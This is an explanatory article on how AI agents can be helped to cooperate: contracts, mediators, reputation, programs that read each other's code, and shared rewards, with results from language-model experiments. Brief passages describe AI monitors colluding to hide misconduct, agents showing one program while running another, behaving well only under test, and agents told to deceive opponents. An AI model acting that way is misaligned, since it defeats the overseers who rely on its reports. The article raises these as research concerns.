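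| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts closed 79 per cent of the gap between the score without a mechanism and the score under full cooperation. Mediation closed 67 per cent, repetition 55 per cent, and the two kinds of reputation 27 and 17 per cent.

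Contracts did much better than mediation only in the public goods game, the one game with three players. If a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, a single refusal stops it from cooperating, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Some models also designed poor mediators for this game, while 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other action.

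The best mechanism also depends on why cooperation fails. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt in which hunting stag together was worth 5. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and at least 4.89 with either kind of reputation. Agents in a stag hunt need reassurance more than a penalty for defecting, and contracts may have confused the weaker models.

These results are for particular designs. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the vote may have helped mediation and contracts, because it meant one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. The agents had no similar way to agree on what counted as a good reputation.

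### Why a fuller record did not help

In theory, the fuller record should have worked better because it distinguishes agents that cheat from agents that punish cheats. One problem was that the models did little to reward good behaviour. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

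Many records were also bad from the start. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all except the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds.

The extra information may have been hard to use. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies came up in the models' written reasoning in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the record covered fewer rounds, and also when the game was less likely to continue, although a lower chance of continuing should have weakened the reason to cooperate. People, too, often judge others by whether they cooperated and ignore why, according to research that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

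### What happens when the highest earners spread

The averages above give each model equal weight, but users would probably switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more when playing against the current mix. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The researchers could not apply this method to reputation because it needs scores for fixed groups of partners.

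Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it died out because the others exploited it. With a mechanism, the models that failed to cooperate lost out instead. Under mediation, GPT-4o started with a score of 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Geminis scored at least 0.85. Removing unreliable partners also helped the models that remained. Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, but its score rose from 0.56 to 0.80 as defectors became rarer.

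The rise to almost 1 came only from changes in the models' shares, and no model learned to cooperate. The result therefore depends on some models already using the mechanism well, and on users being able to tell which models earn most.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In CoopEval's games, the only promise an agent could make was to pay when certain actions occurred. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts about a longer task. Two copies of a model crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so each often needed the other's chips. Each earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over.

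The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. Without contracts, the six models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list, and code enforced it. A player that couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and at each move the judge model reread the negotiation to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

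Contracts enforced by code raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract enforced by code, but only 46 per cent with a contract interpreted by the judge.

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so its mistakes don't seem to explain the difference. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further deals. They made only half as many of these when the contract was in ordinary language. When models turned one down, they often wrote that their contract was already sufficient. The loose wording may have made them wrongly confident that it was.

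Contracts didn't make both players better off when one had much more bargaining power. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, code-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent on average but brought the stronger one no significant gain. The stronger player therefore had little selfish reason to sign, and may have signed because it failed to notice better terms.

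In another version, the players could agree to share the points they earned for finishing. On 39 per cent of these unequal boards, the payments went only one way. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average of 7.4 more points than they gave up. Enforcement makes an agreement reliable without making its terms equal. Each model played only against itself, and all but one played each board once under each kind of contract.

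### A marketplace with cheats

Contracts did less well in the simulated market in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. When an agent received an offer, it could trade honestly, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

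They tested seven additions to this market. The table shows the average total payoff of the honest agents.

| Addition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Mediator that carries out trades** | 1,556 |
| **Freedom to cut and form trading links** | 1,352 |
| **Regulator that fines and suspends cheats** | 1,288 |
| **None** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts with a penalty for breach** | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 1,105 |
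| **Court that charges for complaints** | 852 |
| **Paying to punish others** | 685 |

Even without an added mechanism, the agents could talk, remember how partners had treated them and refuse to trade. A mechanism therefore had less to improve than in CoopEval's one-off games, and any problems it caused could outweigh its benefit. Agreeing a contract took several steps, and the agents rejected or ignored about 30 per cent of the 4,817 contracts that others proposed. They broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6. Using the mediator took one step and cost nothing, and trades made through it went ahead only on terms that neither side could break.

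Ng and Shen also blame the poor result for contracts on low trade, since agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with no addition. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more than four times as many trades brought only 7 per cent more in total.

Choosing partners has an advantage over other kinds of punishment. An agent that cuts its link to a cheat hurts only the cheat, while a farmer who stops clearing a shared channel also hurts himself and the other farmers who use it. Agents in this version also saw public reputation scores, which did not help on their own but may be more useful when agents can act on them by changing partners. Ng and Shen cite an earlier simulation by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19 to 85 per cent when agents could cut ties with defectors.

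Finally, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models and tried six sets of instructions for sabotaging the market that had a mediator. The most damaging cheats wasted honest agents' time with false offers and spread rumours about real trades, for example that an agent was saving its best prices for someone else. The honest agents could confirm that a trade had happened but not why. These cheats reduced the honest agents' total by 13 per cent, to 1,350, which was still higher than their total against simple cheats in the market with no addition.

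Ng and Shen ran each version only once, with a single model. In one of the six sabotage attempts, the honest agents' total rose by 14 per cent, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The mediator's 29 per cent lead over the basic market is stronger evidence than the small gap between contracts and no contracts.

### Who can be trusted to enforce the deal?

A mediator or an enforced contract replaces trust in the other party with trust in whoever carries out the terms. In these experiments, software carried them out and charged nothing. A real mediator might favour one side, or block worthwhile deals for its own profit, as a broker between a buyer and a seller would. Agents that can read each other's code might not need a third party.

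Contracts also require someone to verify what each party did, and nobody can write terms for every situation that might arise. The parties need a form of payment they both value. Money often works, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that someone may be attached to an item that is worth much less to anyone else.

The same mechanisms can help agents cooperate against outsiders. Jackson and Wilkie showed that two firms competing on price can use side payments to keep prices high. Suppose the owners of the two petrol stations each promise to pay their rival half of the monopoly profit if they undercut the rival's price. A station that charged slightly less would win nearly all the customers and nearly all the monopoly profit, but it would have to hand over half of that profit, so it would gain nothing. Both would therefore keep charging the monopoly price, at their customers' expense.

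## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's code?

A contract needs someone to enforce it. Computer programs might be able to cooperate without an enforcer if each could check what the other will do before acting. Suppose Anil and Bala face the farmers' dilemma only once, and each submits a program to choose for them. Before choosing, each program receives the other's source code, the text that determines what it does. Neither farmer can change their program after submitting it. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither farmer could do better by submitting a different one.

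### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. The program that achieves it has two lines:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

The first line compares the two texts without running the other program. If both farmers submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each farmer gets 2. The second line sets the penalty for submitting anything else. If Anil does so, even with a program that always cooperates, Bala's program defects and Anil gets at most 1. So neither farmer gains by switching to a different program. An ordinary promise to cooperate isn't credible because Anil would later gain by breaking it, but here his program acts for him and he can't intervene.

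Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for programs that read each other's code, so a single meeting can have as wide a range of equilibria as a long series of meetings. In one equilibrium, Anil's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and Bala's always cooperates, which gives Anil an average of 2.4 and Bala 1.2. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

The program is also fragile. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either farmer's program would make both defect. So would rewording one program as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Farmers who write their programs separately would almost certainly both defect.

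### Programs that search for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proofs about how programs behave instead of comparing their texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

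When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like a vicious circle. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks it. The theorem says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

- If there were a proof of this statement, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates.
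- Each would then cooperate, so the statement would be true.
- The proof system can establish these two steps from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself.

Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Their texts need not match, and they can even be in different programming languages.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two programs still cooperate if each checks every proof up to a length limit and both limits are high enough.

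Whether programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. This is because Löb's theorem now makes defection self-fulfilling. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect while the trusting program cooperates.

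FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects before it will cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

The main difficulty is finding the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues studied very short programs, but running the programs' proof searches would still have taken an impractical amount of computation. They instead proved theorems about what the programs would do, though the outcomes of a few pairings depended on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Proving how a large AI system will behave would be far harder.

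### Programs that simulate each other

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

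When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating the other. This takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 5 per cent. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both cooperate.

Now suppose Bala submits this program and Anil submits one that cooperates with probability *p*. Bala's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, so Anil's expected payoff is

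1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

This rises with *p* as long as ε is below 1/2, so Anil does best by always cooperating. If ε is 5 per cent, he gets 2 by cooperating and 1.1 by defecting. The program works much like tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the simulation instead of the previous round.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this approach more practical than proofs and more robust than comparing texts, since it responds identically to programs that behave identically. A simulating program can also cooperate with a proof-based one. Suppose Anil's program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead to Bala's. Bala's simulating program either cooperates regardless or copies Anil's, so Anil's program can find the proof and both cooperate.

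Simulation has its own weaknesses. A smaller ε gives defectors less to gain but makes the chain of simulations longer. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, even though it would earn more by defecting. It also fails if the other program can detect that it is being simulated, because that program could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the simulations may never end unless a shared random signal determines when they all stop.

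### When simulation costs something

Simulating another agent takes computation, and one side may be able to simulate the other but not vice versa. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games with these features in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Two small examples show how simulating the other player can make both sides better or worse off.

Suppose Anil can lend Bala a tool. If Bala returns it, each gains 1. If Bala keeps it, Bala gains 2 and Anil loses 1. Bala would keep it, so Anil doesn't lend it and both get 0. Now suppose Anil can pay 0.1 to simulate Bala's program before deciding. There is an equilibrium in which Bala's program keeps the tool 10 per cent of the time. Half the time, Anil simulates the program and lends only if it will return the tool. The rest of the time, Anil lends without checking. Anil gets 0.8 on average and Bala gets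 1. Some cheating has to remain, because Anil wouldn't pay to check a program that never cheated.

In the second example, Bala hides the harvest in one of two barns, chosen at random. If Bala lets Anil onto the farm and they trade, each gains 1. Once there, Anil could break into a barn instead. If he picked the right one, he would gain 2 and Bala would lose 3, but if he picked the wrong one, he would lose 2. Guessing would gain him 0 on average, which is less than he gains by trading, so he trades honestly.

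If Anil can spend 0.1 to simulate Bala's program and find the right barn, robbery earns him 1.9, so honest trade on every visit is no longer an equilibrium. In the best remaining equilibrium for Anil, Bala lets him in only 10 per cent of the time, and Anil simulates the program 25 per cent of the time. On average, Bala gets 0 and Anil gets 0.1, although both got 1 when Anil couldn't run the simulation.

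### Revealing a secret on conditions

In the second example, Bala can't be open without giving away something Anil can exploit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program is committed not to misuse it.

The main example is a country that can't prove its army is strong without also showing inspectors its weak point. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. B would win a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A thinks B has only a 10 per cent chance of being strong, so it offers B 0.2, which only a weak B would accept. A strong B fights and gets 0.6 on average, while A gets 0.2.

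If a strong B opened its bases to inspectors, A would raise its offer to 0.6. But A would also learn where B is vulnerable and might attack there, which would lower B's payoff by, say, 0.15. B therefore keeps its strength secret, and they fight. If they use programs that can read each other's code, B can reveal everything on condition that A's program offers a strong B 0.7 and never attacks the weak point. A strong B then gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3, so each gains 0.1 by avoiding war.

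DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support every efficient outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. This includes outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for ordinary bargaining. The theorem doesn't rule them out here because it assumes that parties can lie about what they know, whereas these parties can stay silent but must tell the truth about anything they reveal.

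This is a strong assumption, because inspectors can't verify everything that matters, such as a government's fear of war. Each side must also be able to check the other's commitments and rely on them. The result doesn't determine which efficient deal the parties will choose, so they can still fight over who gets what.

B doesn't always need to attach conditions to disclosure. If B could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, a strong B would do so, and A would infer from silence that B was weak.

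Sharing code also creates a new risk of leaks, since B's program may contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate part of the program. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, much as in Schlegel and Sun's proposal, and report only what they agreed to reveal.

### Language models that write and read programs

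Proofs and simulations both require exact knowledge of a program. A language model can instead read the code and judge what it is likely to do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

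Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents saw their opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation in which higher-scoring types spread, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

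These results are weak evidence that reading code produced cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. Since each match lasted ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation, so a one-off game would be a better test.

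Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had language models repeatedly rewrite a program in response to a partner's code. This worked in several coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. But these games mainly require agents to match each other's actions, so the results don't show that the agents could resist a temptation to defect.

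By 2026, language models could help write the proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs that Duclaux and colleagues used to show how their programs behave. People wrote the programs that played the games by hand.

### When agents see only part of the code

Few agents would see each other's full code. An agent might know only which company built the other or how it answers some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a clue about its opponent instead of the full code. They proved that the clues are useless if each player can always swap in a program that gives the other the same clue but acts differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is then once more the only equilibrium in which neither player picks a program at random.

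They also ran simulations with eight programs, including a FairBot with limited proof length and a program that always defected. Each program received a clue about its opponent's identity, and they measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the clue removed. A program cooperated if the clue made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent transparency. At 48 per cent transparency, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

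The sharp threshold results partly from the choice of programs and from an assumption about proof length, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another and report misconduct. If two such systems can read each other well, they may be able to agree to stay silent.

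### Can agents trust the code they are shown?

Today's AI agents are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and sharing those numbers doesn't make an agent understandable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which learning agents that were transparent to each other still failed to cooperate. An agent could delegate a decision to a short, readable program, as in the language-model experiments, but the other side would need to know that the agent couldn't override the program.

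An agent could also show one program and run another. Trusted hardware of the kind Schlegel and Sun proposed could help outsiders verify which program is running, although it can be broken into. Testing the agent is no substitute if the agent can tell a test from a real interaction, since it could behave well only in the test.

Even perfect verification can hurt the agent whose code is read. An opponent can search the code for threats the agent would give in to, and if the opponent's code is readable too, its threats become credible. Suppose Anil publishes his program first and Bala has to respond to it. Anil can write a program that cooperates just over half the time if Bala's always cooperates, and never otherwise. Bala's best reply is to always cooperate, which gives Bala a payoff just above 1 and Anil almost 2.5. If both try this at once, their demands clash and both programs defect.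 Agents whose programs read each other can agree on safe Pareto improvements to make such clashes less damaging, but these don't stop either side from making the demand.

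## How far do partly shared goals help?

Contracts, mediators and readable programs change an agent's situation. Another approach changes what agents want, so that each cares somewhat about the others. The prosocial weight *a* is how much an agent values another's payoff relative to its own. We can treat the numbers in the farmers' table as the values of their harvests and assume that Anil wants to maximise the value of his own harvest plus *a* times the value of Bala's.

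Whatever Bala does, Anil gains 1 by spraying and Bala loses 2. Cooperation is therefore dominant for Anil only if 2*a* is more than 1, which means a weight above 1/2. At a lower weight, he sprays just as he would if he cared nothing for Bala. So two farmers who each value the other's harvest at 40 per cent of their own both spray and end up with 1 each.

How much weight an agent must give another's payoff before it cooperates depends on the situation. In Hume's example, the helper loses 1 from a day's help and the neighbour gains 3, so a farmer who weights his neighbour's payoff at more than 1/3 of his own would return the help without a court to enforce it.

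When agents can adjust their behaviour in small steps, even a little concern for each other helps. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each hour of fishing brings in 12 fish minus one for every hour the two spend in total. Selfish fishers spend 4 hours each and catch 16 fish each, but they would catch 18 each if both stopped after 3 hours. If each gives the other's catch half the weight of their own, they stop after about 3.4 hours and catch about 17.6 fish each, which is most of the possible gain.

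### The selfishness level

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how much players must care about everyone's payoffs for a game to have an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which such an equilibrium exists. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, α corresponds to a prosocial weight of α/(1 + α).

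The level is what a player would gain by deviating from the best outcome, divided by the resulting fall in the total. A farmer who starts spraying gains 1 and lowers the total from 4 to 3, so the level is 1 and the required weight is 1/2. In the traveller's dilemma from CoopEval, a seller who charges 4 instead of 5 earns 6 instead of 5, while the total falls from 10 to 8. The level is therefore 1/2, and a weight of 1/3 is enough.

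Apt and Schäfer assign the tragedy of the commons an infinite level. At the lake, when both fishers spend 3 hours, one of them can catch extra fish by staying a few more minutes, which hardly changes the total catch. So only a fisher who values both catches equally will stop at exactly 3 hours. An infinite level means that partial concern can't bring about the very best outcome, though it may come close.

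### Sharing rewards

Self-interested agents can get the same incentives by promising each other part of their earnings. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated the largest share that players can keep with cooperation still dominant. In the farmers' dilemma it is two-thirds. A farmer who defects against a cooperator then keeps 2 of the 3 he earns, the same as he would get by cooperating. Giving away slightly more than a third makes cooperation strictly better. Both farmers have reason to sign such a contract, because it raises their payoffs from 1 to 2.

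Farmers in larger groups must share more of their harvests to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each farmer's cooperation still reduces his own harvest by 1 and adds 2 to the others' harvests, split equally among them. A farmer who values each of the others at more than half of himself will cooperate in a group of any size. But when farmers share their harvests, what each gives away is divided among more people as the group grows. If all share equally with everyone else, cooperating benefits each farmer only if he keeps less than 50 per cent of his harvest in a group of three, about 18 per cent in a group of ten and about 2 per cent in a group of 100.

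It helps if each farmer's choice affects only one neighbour. Each can then keep two-thirds of his payoff, in a group of any size, by giving the other third to the neighbour whose choice affects him. If the farms form a large ring and the effect of each farmer's choice halves with each farm further away, each can keep a third and give a third to each immediate neighbour. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many moves, where learning agents have to estimate it by trial and error.

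These transfers require binding contracts and a currency that everyone values equally. Some players will also refuse to sign. In chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve has no reason to pay for it. If a channel needs only two of three farmers to clear it, equal sharing doesn't settle which two should do it. The result can also seem unfair. In an example from Willis and colleagues, one player's payoffs are about three times the other's, but the smallest sufficient transfers leave both with the same amount, so the richer player might well ask for different terms.

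### When the bad equilibrium survives

In a stag hunt, concern for the other hunter may not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. In the version where a hare is always worth 3, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gives up 3 and brings the other nothing. So if each expects the other to hunt hare, both hunt hare however much weight they give each other's payoffs, even if it equals the weight they give their own.

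Concern for each other reduces the trust the hunters need. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of *a*, hunting stag is the better choice when the other hunter is at least 3/(4 + 4*a*) likely to join in. This threshold is 75 per cent without any concern, 50 per cent with a weight of 1/2 and 37.5 per cent with a weight of 1.

The selfishness level does not capture this problem, because it is zero for any stag hunt, where hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires cooperation to be dominant. In their stag hunt, cooperation becomes dominant when players keep no more than two-thirds of their rewards, but only because two hare hunters get in each other's way and catch 1 each. If one of them switches to stag, that hunter loses 1, but the other catches 3 instead of 1.

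Partial concern doesn't end disputes over how to divide the gains either. If one deal gives Anil 3 and Bala 1, and another gives them the reverse, Anil prefers the first by 2 when he is selfish and by 1 when he gives Bala's payoff half the weight of his own. He has less reason to hold out for the first deal, but he and Bala still want different deals.

### Training agents to care

Researchers have given learning agents a concern for others by adding to their rewards. In work that Willis and colleagues review, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer rewarded agents partly for the group's average result, which helped them reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. Another group trained populations with different degrees of concern for others and found some evidence that mixed populations had more equal payoffs.

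Inequity-averse agents lose reward when they earn less than average, so a free-rider's success gives the others a motive to punish. This motive can overcome the second-order free-rider problem, in which each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Inequity aversion can therefore support cooperation, but perhaps only if agents are able to punish one another.

Agents can also learn how much to share. Ian Gemp and colleagues developed an algorithm that adjusts the shares during training. According to Willis and colleagues, agents trained this way earned less in total than fully cooperative agents in the algorithm's more complex tests, apparently because it was also designed to keep transfers small.

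### What contracts leave out

A contract can reward or punish only what someone can verify. Suppose that in one season out of ten, a pest arrives that the helpful insects don't eat. In those seasons, a farmer who sprays gets 1 and one who doesn't gets 0, whatever the other farmer does. Both farmers can recognise the pest, but they can't prove to a court that it was there.

A contract with heavy fines for spraying works well in ordinary seasons, but it leaves the farmers 2 worse off in total in a bad one, an average loss of 0.2 a season. Without the contract, they would spray every year and lose 2 in each ordinary season, an average of 1.8 a season. Two farmers with prosocial weights above 1/2 could avoid both losses, because they would spray only in bad seasons.

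Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) studied the general problem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the highest total payoff the agents could reach and the total in the best equilibrium for self-interested agents under a given mechanism. In the example, the gap with the contract is 0.2.

Huang and colleagues' theorem covers fines, payments, recommendations and other mechanisms that can't distinguish between certain states of the world. It assumes that under every such mechanism, there is some chance of a state in which no outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium, so every mechanism leaves a gap between the highest total and what the agents reach in equilibrium. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough concern for others makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state. This requires the agents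 to know which state they are in, even though the mechanism can't depend on it.

This proof relies mostly on the assumption. In the states the assumption describes, self-interested agents must fall short of the best total, and they can't make up the shortfall in other states because no outcome exceeds the best total. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how much those states matter.

Huang and colleagues give two cases in which they arise. In one, the evidence looks the same whether or not someone defected, so a contract can't treat defectors differently. In the other, the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from defecting. They accept that the theorem doesn't apply if contracts can cover everything, but consider such contracts unrealistic.

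Some contracts can get around missing evidence, however. Anil and Bala could agree that spraying is allowed whenever both declare a bad season. In an ordinary season, neither gains from a false declaration, because both would then spray and get 1 instead of 2. In a bad season, both gain by declaring it. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that contracts needn't describe the state of the world if, among other conditions, the parties can foresee the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these conditions, because real contracts are complex and people's reasoning is limited.

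Even when the assumption holds, the gap may be small. The theorem's lower bound on the gap is only the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any inefficient outcome.

### Testing contracts and concern

Huang and colleagues tested five language models on one-off prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, told as stories about AI safety. In the main version, players also chose between high and low effort, which contracts could not observe. Applied to the farmers' dilemma, their formula gives these payoffs when both cooperate:

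| | Bala makes high effort | Bala makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil makes high effort** | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2.00 |
| **Anil makes low effort** | 2.00, 1.58 | 1.50, 1.50 |

If one farmer works hard, the other does better by slacking, so a contract that only enforces cooperation can't make it an equilibrium for both to work hard. But an equilibrium in which one slacks loses only 0.08 of the total 3.67. To eliminate this loss, each farmer would need a prosocial weight of at least 2/3.

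The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither goal. The table shows how often pairs reached the outcome with the highest total, averaged over the five models.

| | Own payoff | Neither goal | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, no contract** | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced agreement** | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
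| **Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract** | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| **Stag hunt, no contract** | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| **Stag hunt, unenforced agreement** | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| **Stag hunt, enforced contract** | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

Hidden effort seems to explain much of the selfish agents' shortfall. When the players had no effort to hide, selfish agents with enforced contracts fell short by only 16 percentage points in each game, a gap that could be due to chance.

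The table exaggerates the loss, though, because it counts a pair as failing even if one player slacked slightly. Selfish pairs with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent of what prosocial pairs earned without a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent in the stag hunt.

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents to be intrinsically prosocial. The results in the middle column weaken this conclusion, since models with neither goal did very well once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one. These models may have been following instructions, because a sample prompt told them to honour their commitment. The agents in the last column were also following instructions, and they had complete concern for the group, so the experiments provide little evidence about partly shared goals.

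Huang and colleagues also used the models' choices in the simpler games to estimate how prosocial the models were without being told to be. Converted to prosocial weights, the estimates were about 0.8 or more for GPT-4o, 0.1 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only GPT-4o's weight was high enough to produce cooperation in the farmers' dilemma.

In a second experiment, five agents fished a lake as in GovSim, and the fish either doubled every month or multiplied by a random factor of 1.5 or 2.5. Groups of only prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of only selfish ones, and their fish lasted about four months longer. When the fish doubled every month, a group could catch at most about 600 tons in a year. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons.

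Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons when growth was steady and made no clear difference when it was random. Agents often set catch limits far too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member only 1.5 tons a month until the lake had recovered to 75 tons, although each could take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. Agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was wasteful. With steady growth, they could have written an ideal contract, so the smaller catch was due to poor drafting rather than the limit that the theorem describes.

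### Exploitation and selection

A farmer with a prosocial weight above 1/2 cooperates even with a neighbour who always sprays, and gets 0 while the neighbour gets 3. Similarly, the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on both players' combined reward did badly against greedy agents. In the fishing experiment, a single selfish agent could cause the lake to collapse.

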